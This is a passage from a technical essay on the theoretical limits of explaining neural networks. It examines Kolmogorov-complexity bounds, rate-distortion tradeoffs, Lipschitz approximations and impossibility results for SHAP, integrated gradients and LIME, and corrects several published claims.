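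Their network had 20,100 weights. The squared errors in its predictions of those weights initially totaled 90.16. Ordinary training reduced the total to 32.10. Alternating training with a step that replaced the weights with the network's own predictions reduced it to 0.86, or an average error of 0.0065 per weight, so the copy was close but not exact. The network also relied on a fixed table of random numbers, larger than the set of trained weights, which it didn't have to reproduce. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such networks don't truly replicate themselves because they depend on outside machinery for training and copying.

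Chang and Lipson then trained a network to recognise handwritten digits as well as reproduce its own weights. It reached 90.41 percent accuracy on the digits, against 96.33 percent for an identical network trained only on digits, and its copy of its weights got worse as training continued. So storing knowledge of its own weights seems to take up capacity a network could use for other knowledge. A language model would have the same problem on a far larger scale, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for learning its weights.

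An agent that can read its weights from disk can copy the 14-gigabyte file with one command, which gives it a complete description of the weights. It can't read the whole file into its context at once, but it can work through the file in pieces, write programs to analyse it, or run a second copy of itself with some weights changed. An outside researcher with the same file and tools could do all of this too, so the file makes self-study possible but doesn't give the agent privileged access to itself.

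### Larger systems and human-AI teams

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues for the much broader conclusion that language models can't fully explain themselves, and that neither a larger system nor people and models working together can fully explain them.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to which Hayek also compared his claim, limits what a sufficiently complex formal system can prove, not what it can describe. Gödel's proof depends on such a system being able to describe its own formulas and proofs. But Cheng's argument about self-explanation relies on reading the theorem as proof that such a system can't fully describe itself from within. Cheng would also have to show that the theorem applies to a language model, which doesn't work by deriving theorems from axioms.

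Cheng objects to explanation by a larger system by asking who would explain the larger system. But people can accept an explanation before anyone has explained the explainer. A mechanic can explain an engine although nobody can fully explain the mechanic's brain. Cheng's question does raise a problem of trust, because people need some reason to believe what a larger model writes about a smaller one. Sometimes they can check the explanation without knowing how the larger model found it. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Explanations of a network are usually harder to check than that, so the difficulty is a practical one.

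Cheng rejects human-AI teams as a solution because the human brain can't fully explain itself either, and argues that combining two such systems doesn't help because the limit comes from logic, not computing power. But the team has to explain the model, not itself, and two people who can't see the backs of their own heads can still see each other's. The diagonal argument works only if the target can obtain the prediction and do something else, and a team can keep its predictions from the model. Computing power also matters. Lloyd reports that Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program given on the order of $T^2$ steps can compute answers that no program can compute in $T$ steps.

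Cheng's main argument, which doesn't use self-reference, is that no set of human-readable rules completely describes a language model's behaviour. A set that did would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

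The history shows only that the rules people got from interviews were too weak. We can infer little from it about rules that someone might find by studying a trained network. Even if no set of rules captured everything, some valuable capabilities might still have good explanations.

Cheng's own example of human skill, a cook in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cuts up oxen with perfect technique, also weakens the claim. Cheng allows that a thick enough manual could in theory describe what the cook does, but says that writing it is impossible in practice. If the same is true of language models, their capabilities can be described in theory, and the important question is how long an accurate description has to be.

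## How short a faithful explanation can be

Even if people could in theory write down everything a model does, the description might have to be long. Rao concludes that a short explanation of a complex model must leave something out. Rao compares the model with any simpler function offered as its explanation, and measures the explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang reach the same conclusion for a model that does well at a complex task. They count the explanation's characters and use Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex the task is. The proofs show much less about how much a short explanation must leave out, and some of Rao's stronger claims are wrong as stated.

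### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Let $f$ be the function a model computes and $g$ the function that someone offers as an explanation. The theorem is that if $K(g) < K(f)$, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$.
2. Then the shortest program for $g$, which has $K(g)$ bits, also computes $f$.
3. So the shortest program for $f$ has at most $K(g)$ bits, which contradicts $K(g) < K(f)$.

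Rao requires the explanation to be simpler by more than some constant, but the proof works without the constant. It relies almost entirely on the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, and a function has only one complexity. The theorem therefore applies to a tax table as well as to a neural network.

It also concerns the function, not the weight file, whose size only sets an upper limit on $K(f)$. If every weight in the last layer of a seven-billion-weight language model is set to zero, the model gives every next word the same probability whatever the text. The file still takes up 112 billion bits, but a very short program computes the same function. Training can also produce a large file that computes a simple function, as when a network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face.

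Rao also states the trade-off in terms of practical sizes, such as the number of weights in a network or nodes in a decision tree, and claims that the error must grow as the model gets bigger and the explanation gets smaller. The model with the zeroed layer is a counterexample, since it is huge but one sentence explains its outputs exactly. The proof assumes that size is a good estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, but Rao's encodings only show that complexity can't be much greater than size.

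The Complexity Gap Theorem guarantees only one wrong input, whether or not that error matters. Suppose a model reads strings of 1,000 bits and answers "no" to all of them except one randomly chosen password. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, because any program for it must contain the password. The explanation "It always answers no" is much simpler and is wrong on one input in $2^{1000}$. It would be excellent for most purposes, but if the password unlocks something dangerous, it leaves out the input that matters most.

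This affects Rao's conclusion that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof relies on the claim that the error stops being negligible once models are complex enough. But the lower limit it uses is the smallest possible distance between two different outputs, which doesn't grow with complexity. If the password gets longer, the model gets more complex, but the explanation "it always answers no" is wrong on an even smaller share of inputs. Rao's conclusion holds for such a model if "negligible" means no mistakes, but not if it means few mistakes. Rao's advice that regulators should specify how much error they will accept is sound either way. A law that demanded full explainability and tolerated no error would require an explanation as complex as the model.

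### Inputs that never occur

Two common measures of an explanation's error are worst-case error, which is its largest disagreement with the model on any input, and average error, which weights each disagreement by how often the input occurs. Any explanation simpler than the model has a worst-case error above zero, but its average error can be zero if it disagrees with the model only on inputs that never occur. Rao claims in Lemma 2.15 that both errors are always above zero, which is correct only for worst-case error.

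For example, take a model that reads strings of 20 bits. It answers "no" to every string that begins with 0. For each of the 524,288 strings that begin with 1, someone chose its answer in advance by tossing a coin. The shortest program for this model almost certainly has about 524,288 bits. But if users only enter strings that begin with 0, the explanation "it always answers no" has an average error of zero.

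Rao's proof handles such cases by constructing a second model that agrees with the original on the inputs that occur and follows a simple rule on the rest. This second model may be much simpler than the original. The proof treats this as a contradiction on the grounds that the second model plus a list of corrections would be too short a description of the original. But the list can be as long as necessary, and in the example it takes up about 524,288 bits, so there is no contradiction.

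An explanation with zero average error therefore only has to be as long as the shortest program that agrees with the model on the inputs that occur. For a language model, this could be much shorter than a program that agrees with it on every input, because nearly all possible sequences of tokens are gibberish that nobody will type. Nobody knows how much shorter. The saving also depends on users continuing to behave as before. An attacker looking for odd behaviour in the 20-bit model, for example, would try the strings that begin with 1.

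### Length and error for a table of coin tosses

A model whose yes-or-no answers were chosen at random and then fixed is about as hard to explain as a model can be. If its inputs have $n$ bits, it amounts to a table with $2^n$ entries. In Theorem 2.21, Rao claims that for nearly all such tables, every explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With $n = 10$, the table has 1,024 entries, and the claim covers explanations of up to about 1,014 bits.

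This can't be right, because a program with that many bits could store most of the table. If we ignore the few instructions it needs, it could store 1,014 answers and output "no" for the other 10 inputs, so it would be wrong on at most 10 of the 1,024 inputs, or less than 1 percent. Even 513 bits are enough to keep the error to at most a quarter. The program stores half of the table and uses one more bit to record whether the remaining answers are mostly yes or mostly no, so it gets at most 256 inputs wrong.

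The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Take any one explanation. The probability that a random table agrees with it on at least three quarters of the entries is at most $e^{-2^n/8}$. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of $k$ bits or fewer, so the probability that at least one of them does this well is at most

$$2^{k+1} \times e^{-2^n/8} \approx 2^{\,k+1-0.18 \times 2^n}.$$

This number is small only when $k$ is less than about $0.18 \times 2^n$. Rao lets $k$ go up to nearly $2^n$ and says that the second factor still outweighs the first. But for $n = 10$ and $k = 1{,}014$ the product is about $2^{830}$, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit a probability. For this $n$, the argument works only up to roughly 184 bits, or about 173 to keep Rao's stated failure probability of $2^{-n}$.

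The corrected figure is close to the best anyone could prove. Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which Rao uses elsewhere in the paper, gives the smallest number of bits that can store a long record when a certain share of it may be wrong. For coin tosses with a share $\delta$ of wrong entries, the minimum number of bits per entry is

$$R(\delta) = 1 + \delta \log_2 \delta + (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

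For a table of 1,024 entries, this gives the values in the right-hand column below. The middle column is for a program that stores part of the table and guesses the rest, getting half of its guesses right.

| Wrong answers allowed | Store part, guess the rest | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 1% | 1,004 bits | 941 bits |
| 5% | 922 bits | 731 bits |
| 10% | 819 bits | 544 bits |
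| 25% | 512 bits | 193 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The figures leave out a constant for the program's instructions, and real codes only approach the minimum as tables get longer. The better codes spread the errors across the table. At 25 percent, for instance, the program generates a fixed list of about $2^{193}$ tables, and the 193 bits specify one that is close to the true table.

Even when a function has no pattern, allowing 10 percent of the answers to be wrong cuts the explanation's length nearly in half. Trained models do have patterns, so the first bits of an explanation should correct more errors than they would for coin tosses. A trained model could still have a long tail of special cases that each take many bits to explain. Nobody can calculate this tradeoff between length and accuracy for a large model, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

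Earlier work applied the same idea to single decisions. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for a set of input features sufficient to keep a classifier's expected score nearly constant. The length of an explanation is then the number of features it includes, which is much easier to determine than the length of the shortest program.

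### Smooth functions

Many models behave less erratically than a table of coin tosses. If a small change in the input can only cause a small change in the output, then knowing the output at one point tells us roughly what it is nearby. Rao studies functions with this property, called Lipschitz functions. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$, they satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert,$$

where $\lVert x - y\rVert$ is the distance between the inputs and $L$ is a fixed number that limits how steep the function can be.

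Suppose a model takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $L$. We can explain it approximately by dividing the range of each number into $m$ equal parts, which makes $m^d$ cubes, and storing the model's output at the centre of each cube. No input is further than $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. An $m$ of at least $L\sqrt{d}/(2\delta)$ is enough to keep the error within $\delta$.

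With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a model with one input needs 10 stored values. With two inputs it needs 225, with three it needs 5,832, and with ten it needs about a thousand trillion. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the number of stored values then has more than 1,900 digits. The number of values grows more slowly with accuracy than with the number of inputs, but for a model with $d$ inputs, halving the error still multiplies it by about $2^d$.

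These numbers are upper limits because they come from a method that works for every Lipschitz function. A particular function may have a far shorter explanation. For example, the average brightness of the 784 pixels is a Lipschitz function, and "add up the pixel values and divide by 784" explains it exactly. An upper limit doesn't show that explanations have to be long, so it doesn't support Rao's claim that the length of any reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

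Rao also claims that the worst-case error of a $k$-bit explanation of a Lipschitz function is at least some multiple of $L \times 2^{-k/d}$. The constant function 0 is a counterexample, because it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every $L$ and a short program can reproduce it with no error. The proof assumes that the function actually changes at rate $L$, but $L$ is only the fastest rate allowed.

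The weaker claim that some Lipschitz functions need very long explanations is true. Suppose we divide the inputs into $m^d$ small cubes again and toss a coin for each cube. On heads, the function rises to a peak of height $L/(2m)$ at the centre of the cube, and on tails it sinks to an equally deep pit. With suitable slopes, all these functions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. We can tell from any explanation with an error smaller than $L/(2m)$ whether each cube has a peak or a pit, so explaining most of these functions this accurately takes about $m^d$ bits. With ten inputs, $L = 1$ and an error just below 0.05, that is about ten billion bits.

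So smoothness alone doesn't determine how long an explanation must be. A trained model could be more like the average brightness or the peaks and pits, and we can only find out which by studying it.

One reason for optimism, given by Rao, is that real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. If inputs of 1,000 numbers all lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the size of an explanation that only has to work on that surface grows with the exponent 10 instead of 1,000. This is a huge improvement, but the example above needed a thousand trillion values for just ten dimensions.

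### Local explanations

An explanation that only has to work near one input can be much shorter. If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output stays within $\delta$ of $f(x_0)$ for every input within $\delta/L$ of $x_0$. So a single number is a good enough explanation there, and the number of bits needed to store it grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

Rao claims that the same is true in a ball of any radius $r$ around $x_0$, with a length proportional to $\log(Lr/\delta)$. For larger balls, the proof divides the ball into many small ones and describes a program that finds the small ball containing the input and returns its value. But the program needs a source for these values, and there can be about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ of them, which is ten billion for ten inputs, $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a radius of 0.5. If the program gets them by running the model, the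 model is part of the explanation. And if the claim were true for every radius, it would hold for a ball that covers all possible inputs, so even the function with random peaks and pits would have a very short global explanation.

The result for small balls is correct and shows that local explanations can be far shorter than global ones. But each local explanation covers very little of the input space. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 fills about one part in four trillion of the space, so covering all of it would take at least four trillion explanations. The explanation in the proof also amounts to "the output is about 0.7 near here", which matches what the model does in that region but gives no reason for it. Feature attribution is meant to give more of the reasons, but it has impossibility theorems of its own.

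### Performance, complexity and faithfulness

Rao's theorems apply to good and bad models alike. A bad model can be very easy to explain, for example if it answers "no" to everything. Suzuki and Wang ask how long an explanation has to be if the model does well at a complex task.

Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ measures in bits how unlikely the model makes that answer: 0 bits if the answer is certain and 10 bits if its probability is 1 in 1,024. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when it receives $x$. Finally, let $e_x$ be a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to $x$, meaning that a fixed interpreting program can work out the probability of every answer from it. If the explanation has $|e_x|$ characters of $b$ bits each, then

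$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + b|e_x| + 2\log_2\big(b|e_x| + 1\big) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every model, prompt and answer. In words, the unlikeliness of the answer plus the length of the explanation, with a small correction, must be at least the complexity of the answer, up to a constant.

The inequality holds because we can turn an explanation into a program that outputs the answer $y$. The program contains the explanation and uses it to calculate the probability of every possible answer. It then identifies $y$ by its label in a code that gives likelier answers shorter labels, so the label for $y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The separate logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. The whole program can't be shorter than the shortest program that outputs $y$.

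For example, suppose the answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of $2^{-200}$. The explanation and the correction must supply the other 800 bits. The correction is about 19 bits, which leaves about 781 for the explanation. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs 112 characters at 7 bits per ASCII character. That is about the length of a sentence, which a person can read and understand in a few seconds.

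Averaging the inequality over the prompts and answers that occur gives what Suzuki and Wang call a quadrilemma. They say that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The model works in a complex environment, where good answers have high complexity given their prompts.
- The model performs well, so it gives good answers a high probability.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires it to be short.
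- The explanation is completely faithful.

Users can sometimes give up performance. A bank, for example, could replace a large model with a small one that people can understand completely, and accept worse predictions. Suzuki and Wang mention this possibility but expect that most users will want to keep the better model, even if that means giving up complete faithfulness.

A complex environment doesn't always need a long explanation. Suppose the correct answer is a record of 1,000 coin tosses that the model has no information about. The record's complexity is about 1,000 bits, but the model can do no better than give every possible record a probability of $2^{-1000}$, which also corresponds to 1,000 bits. The two quantities cancel, so the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation, and "it guesses at random" is enough. A long explanation is necessary only when the model predicts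 something that no short program could produce from the prompt, which usually means that the model has learned some facts.

The size of the constant depends on the interpreting program, which can contain knowledge of its own. "It replies with the first chapter of *Moby-Dick*" is a complete explanation only for an interpreter that has a copy of the book. The theorem is still valid, because one has to choose the interpreter before looking at the models. But if the interpreter is a person or a language model with a great deal of knowledge, the constant may be much larger than the 800 bits in the example, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing for a single short answer.

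Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality also applies to explanations of what happens inside a model, if we treat the model's internal states as part of its output.

### One prompt or many

For a single prompt, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can output any answer by containing it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much greater than the answer's length. A 200-word answer has about 1,100 characters, which most people could read in about a minute. Averaging over prompts only changes the limit to the average length of the answers. The limit is higher for models that produce images, because an image can take up millions of bits.

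Suzuki and Wang note that the result also covers global explanations, because a global explanation must be at least as long as any local one, up to a constant. But this only raises the minimum to about the length of the longest answer, which is still far shorter than a model. They calculate that someone reading nonstop at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each would take four years to read. Memorising it is even less realistic, since the record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits. People therefore can't use a weight file as an explanation, but these figures don't rule out a complete explanation that is much shorter than the file.

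We can get a stronger result for global explanations by treating many prompts as one. Combine $m$ prompts into a single long prompt and their answers into a single long answer. A program for the long answer needs to contain the global explanation $e$ only once, followed by a label for each answer. By the same reasoning as before,

$$b|e| + 2\log_2\big(b|e|+1\big) \;\ge\; C(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 Q(y_i \mid x_i) + c.$$

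The sum on the right is negative or zero, and it subtracts the total number of bits in the labels. Whether the right-hand side grows with $m$ depends on what the model has learned.

A model could memorise the phone numbers of a million people, each with ten random digits, and always give the right number when someone enters a name. One phone number contains about 33 bits, so explaining the model's answer to a single prompt requires at most five characters. Explaining its answers to all million prompts requires about 33 million bits, or 4.7 million characters, which would take about 72 hours to read at the speed that Suzuki and Wang assume. This explanation can't be shortened without losing some of the numbers, because they have no pattern.

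A model that adds numbers also produces millions of digits when it answers a million sums, but a short program can compute them all from the prompts. $C$ hardly grows as we include more sums, so the inequality never requires a long explanation.

Combining prompts therefore increases the bound, but only as long as new answers contain information that the program couldn't already compute. The growth has to stop eventually, because the model's own code and weights are a complete explanation. For a language model that can do arithmetic and has stored a huge number of facts, most of the length probably comes from the facts. This agrees with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the amount of detail in the world makes large networks hard to summarise.

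### What these bounds don't cover

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result applies only to completely faithful explanations. It places no limit on an explanation that gets one probability slightly wrong. The explanation "the model has memorised a million phone numbers and gives the right one when asked" leaves out every digit, but for many purposes it's better than the full list. They suggest that future work should measure partial faithfulness and look for limits on it.

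Suzuki and Wang also admit that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. If someone found a short program that wrote as well as a large language model, the quadrilemma would no longer be a problem for language. They think this is unlikely, because programs couldn't write good text until large models arrived, but they describe their view as a hypothesis.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores computing time, a limitation they mention and one that applies to Rao's results as well. For example, a short program could play Go perfectly by working through every possible continuation of the game. Perfect play therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, and the program explains it completely. But no computer could ever finish the calculation, and reading the program wouldn't help anyone understand why a particular move is good.

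## What feature attribution leaves out

Feature attribution produces some of the shortest explanations in use. It gives one number for each part of the input, so a loan application with 20 entries gets 20 numbers, however large the model is. The bounds on explanation length imply that 20 numbers can't capture everything a complex model does. But attribution also fails on functions simple enough to describe in one sentence, and complexity can't be the reason for those failures.

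### Three ways to score the parts of an input

SHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features of the input are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Suppose a loan model gives 10 points to applicants with neither a high income nor a clean credit record, 30 to those with only the income, 20 to those with only the record and 70 to those with both. To explain a result of 70, SHAP starts with neither feature and adds them one at a time. If income comes first, it adds 20 points and the record then adds 40. If the record comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 50. Averaging over the two orders gives income a score of 35 and the record a score of 25.

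Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, write the score of feature $j$ among $d$ features as

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi} \big[v(S_\pi \cup \{j\}) - v(S_\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all orders of the features, $S_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The other features take values from a baseline, which can be a single example, like the applicant with neither feature, or a whole dataset. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, which here is $70 - 10 = 60$.

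Integrated gradients divides up the same difference by using slopes. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $b$, such as an all-black picture, to the actual input $x$. At each small step it measures how fast the output would change if only feature $j$ changed. It then averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

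For example, suppose the model multiplies two numbers, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the input is $(2, 3)$. The slope for the first number equals the second number, which rises from 0 to 3 between the baseline and the input and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the first number's change, 2, gives a score of 3. The second number also gets 3, so the scores add up to the output, 6.

The weighted sum that LIME fits near one input is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. For random variations $z_1, z_2, \dots$ of the input, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

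$$\sum_i s_i\Big(f(z_i) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is larger for variations closer to the original. The weights $w_j$ are the scores. If the model squares a number, LIME's line near 3 has a slope of about 6, which is accurate for small changes. At 10, a line through the point $(3, 9)$ with that slope gives 51, but the model outputs 100.

### Different functions with the same scores

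Suppose a model has two on/off inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. When both are on, the output is 0. To explain that output against a baseline with both inputs off, SHAP switches them on one at a time. The first raises the output to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input contributes $+1$ in one order and $-1$ in the other, and SHAP averages these to give both inputs a score of 0. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same scores, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether switching off one input would change the output.

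Integrated gradients has the same problem. A smooth version of the function is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and its slope for $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. This slope falls steadily from 1 to $-1$ between the baseline and the input, so it averages 0.

Changing the baseline separates these two models but gives other models identical scores. If the baseline is all four combinations with equal probability, each input of the "exactly one" model gets $-0.25$, while each input of the constant model still gets 0. But a model that outputs 1 minus half the number of inputs that are on gets the same scores as the "exactly one" model. Like that model, it outputs 0 with both inputs on, but with both off it outputs 1, while the "exactly one" model outputs 0.

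A function of 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 outputs, one for each combination of inputs. SHAP reduces them to 20 scores, so infinitely many functions share any given set of scores. No choice of baseline solves this problem in general.

LIME does somewhat better on the "exactly one" model if it uses only the closest variations. It then fits the surrogate $2 - x_1 - x_2$ to the original input and the two variations with one input off. This surrogate correctly predicts that switching off either input alone raises the output to 1, but it predicts 2 when both are off, and the model outputs 0.

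Interactions like this are common in language. Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives "not" a rating of $-1$, "bad" $-3$ and "not bad" $+2$, with 0 for an empty review. SHAP gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0, yet deleting "bad" would lower the rating by 3 points. People sometimes read a score of zero as no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The inference may have been correct, but the scores alone couldn't justify it.

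### Perfect surrogates and partial ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If the explanation agreed with the model on everything, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. She concluded that people should use models they can understand from the start for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin's argument uses the same fact as Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, that two functions which agree on every input are the same function. But a function can be written in both readable and unreadable forms, as prime numbers can be identified by a rule or a lookup table. A readable surrogate that matched a network on every input would explain the network's behaviour very well. It would also be the better model to use, so Rudin's practical advice would still hold. Her warning matters most for surrogates that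 are nearly right, because users often don't know which inputs they get wrong.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove a similar result for methods like SHAP and LIME, which remove features and measure how the output changes. In their example, a system recommends 4 units of insulin to a patient with three positive test results, A, B and C, and gives them weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what it would recommend without C. The weights for A and B add up to 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. Each set of weights adds up to the recommendation it explains, but the two sets contradict each other.

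Zhang and colleagues call an explanation efficient if it gives the model's exact output for the input it explains, and consistent if the same explanation serves for every input. They prove that if a model is too complex to be readable, no explanation of it can be efficient, consistent and readable at once, because an explanation that was both efficient and consistent would be the same function as the model. SHAP explanations aren't consistent, and the original network, used as its own explanation, isn't readable.

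One can also give up exactness and keep a single surrogate. Zhang and colleagues call such a surrogate "truthful" if it captures everything about the model that the permitted kind of formula can express, which may be very little. If the formula can contain only a constant and a weight for each input, the truthful surrogate for the "exactly one" model is the constant 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in all four cases.

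Other partial explanations are more useful. If a hospital learns that a classifier relies on a watermark printed on its X-rays, it has good reason to stop using the classifier, even if it knows nothing else about how the classifier works. Suzuki and Wang recommend this kind of explanation, but it still has to be right about the parts it covers, and theorems about length can't guarantee that.

### Predicting what the model would do

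Most people who consult attribution scores want to know what would happen if the input were different. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and the hospital may ask whether the watermark affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

Their theorem applies to any method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, as in the loan example. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but the term doesn't mean that the scores completely explain the model. Second, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

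An example with one feature shows why the method fails. Two loan models both give 5 points to an applicant who earns $50,000 and 15 points to someone with no income. Between $40,000 and $60,000, the first model adds one point for every extra $10,000 and the second subtracts one. With no income as the baseline, the attribution score for income must be $5 - 15 = -10$ in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

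The general proof works in the same way. It takes any behaviour near the input and adjusts the model far away from it until the feature gets whatever score one likes. This requires two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

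Now suppose someone uses any rule at all to decide from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let $r$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right about a rising model, and $q$ its lowest probability of being right about a falling one. The theorem says that

$$r + q \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ without looking at the scores. The theorem applies to people as well as computer programs, as long as the scores are their only information about the model. It doesn't apply to someone who also knows, for instance, that the model never penalises a higher income.

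A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of the score contradicts the curve's direction at $x = 1$ for 25 to 50 percent of these curves. This is correct if the baseline values average zero, a condition they omit. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2 percent of the curves, so the error rate depends heavily on the baseline.

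The experiments with trained networks are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and measured how the network's output changed. They then checked whether the attribution scores could predict both the direction of the change and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

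SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some tables but not others. On images, every method was close to guessing, though the tests covered single pixels and a person is more likely to ask about a whole object or a watermark. SHAP and integrated gradients often failed to give even the general direction in these tests. Hayek's distinction between principle and detail would lead us to expect a simple explanation to get the direction right and miss the specifics.

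Attribution can answer some questions reliably. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient at an input shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this second task. SHAP shows how one rule divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the features, but few users want to know that.

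Making a specific change and running the model is often a better way to find out what that change does. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and someone wants to know whether altering one feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent. According to a formula in the same paper, each randomly chosen alteration has at least a 40 percent chance of revealing such an effect, so five runs have at least a $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 percent, chance of finding it. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 percent chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and at the same rate 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

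### The cost of exact answers

Exact Shapley values can also take too long to compute. The direct method requires the model's output for every subset of the features, or $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features. That is 1,048,576 for 20 features and more than $10^{301}$ for a prompt of 1,000 words.

Van den Broeck and colleagues investigated which models allow a shortcut for computing SHAP scores. They proved that if the features are statistically independent, computing the scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. Their method calculates this average under different sets of feature probabilities and then solves a system of linear equations. For 20 on/off features, it needs about 800 averages instead of a million model evaluations.

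The shortcut helps only if the averages are easy to compute. They are easy for linear regression, because the average output is the output for the average input. They are also easy for decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. They are hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, and for neural networks that use the same curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values for these models is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Nobody knows a fast method for that, and most theorists think none exists.

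A logistic regression model with 20 features has only 21 weights, and anyone can read them. So the difficulty of computing its SHAP scores comes from how the scores are defined, not from the size of the model. If the features depend on one another, the computation can be hard even for a model that just outputs one of its inputs.

In practice, estimates are usually enough. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the features are independent, one can estimate a feature's score by picking random orders of the features and filling in the missing ones with random values from the baseline. With 10,000 samples, at two model runs each, the standard error of the score is at most 0.01, regardless of the number of features. But a more precise estimate of a SHAP score doesn't answer the applicant's question any better.

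*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies other local explanations that are closer to what people ask for. One is the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, and another is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, as in "the journal rejected the paper because it has more than ten pages and tiny print". The paper compares three kinds of yes/no model: decision diagrams (which include decision trees), perceptrons (which have a single layer of weights), and networks with several layers.

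| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
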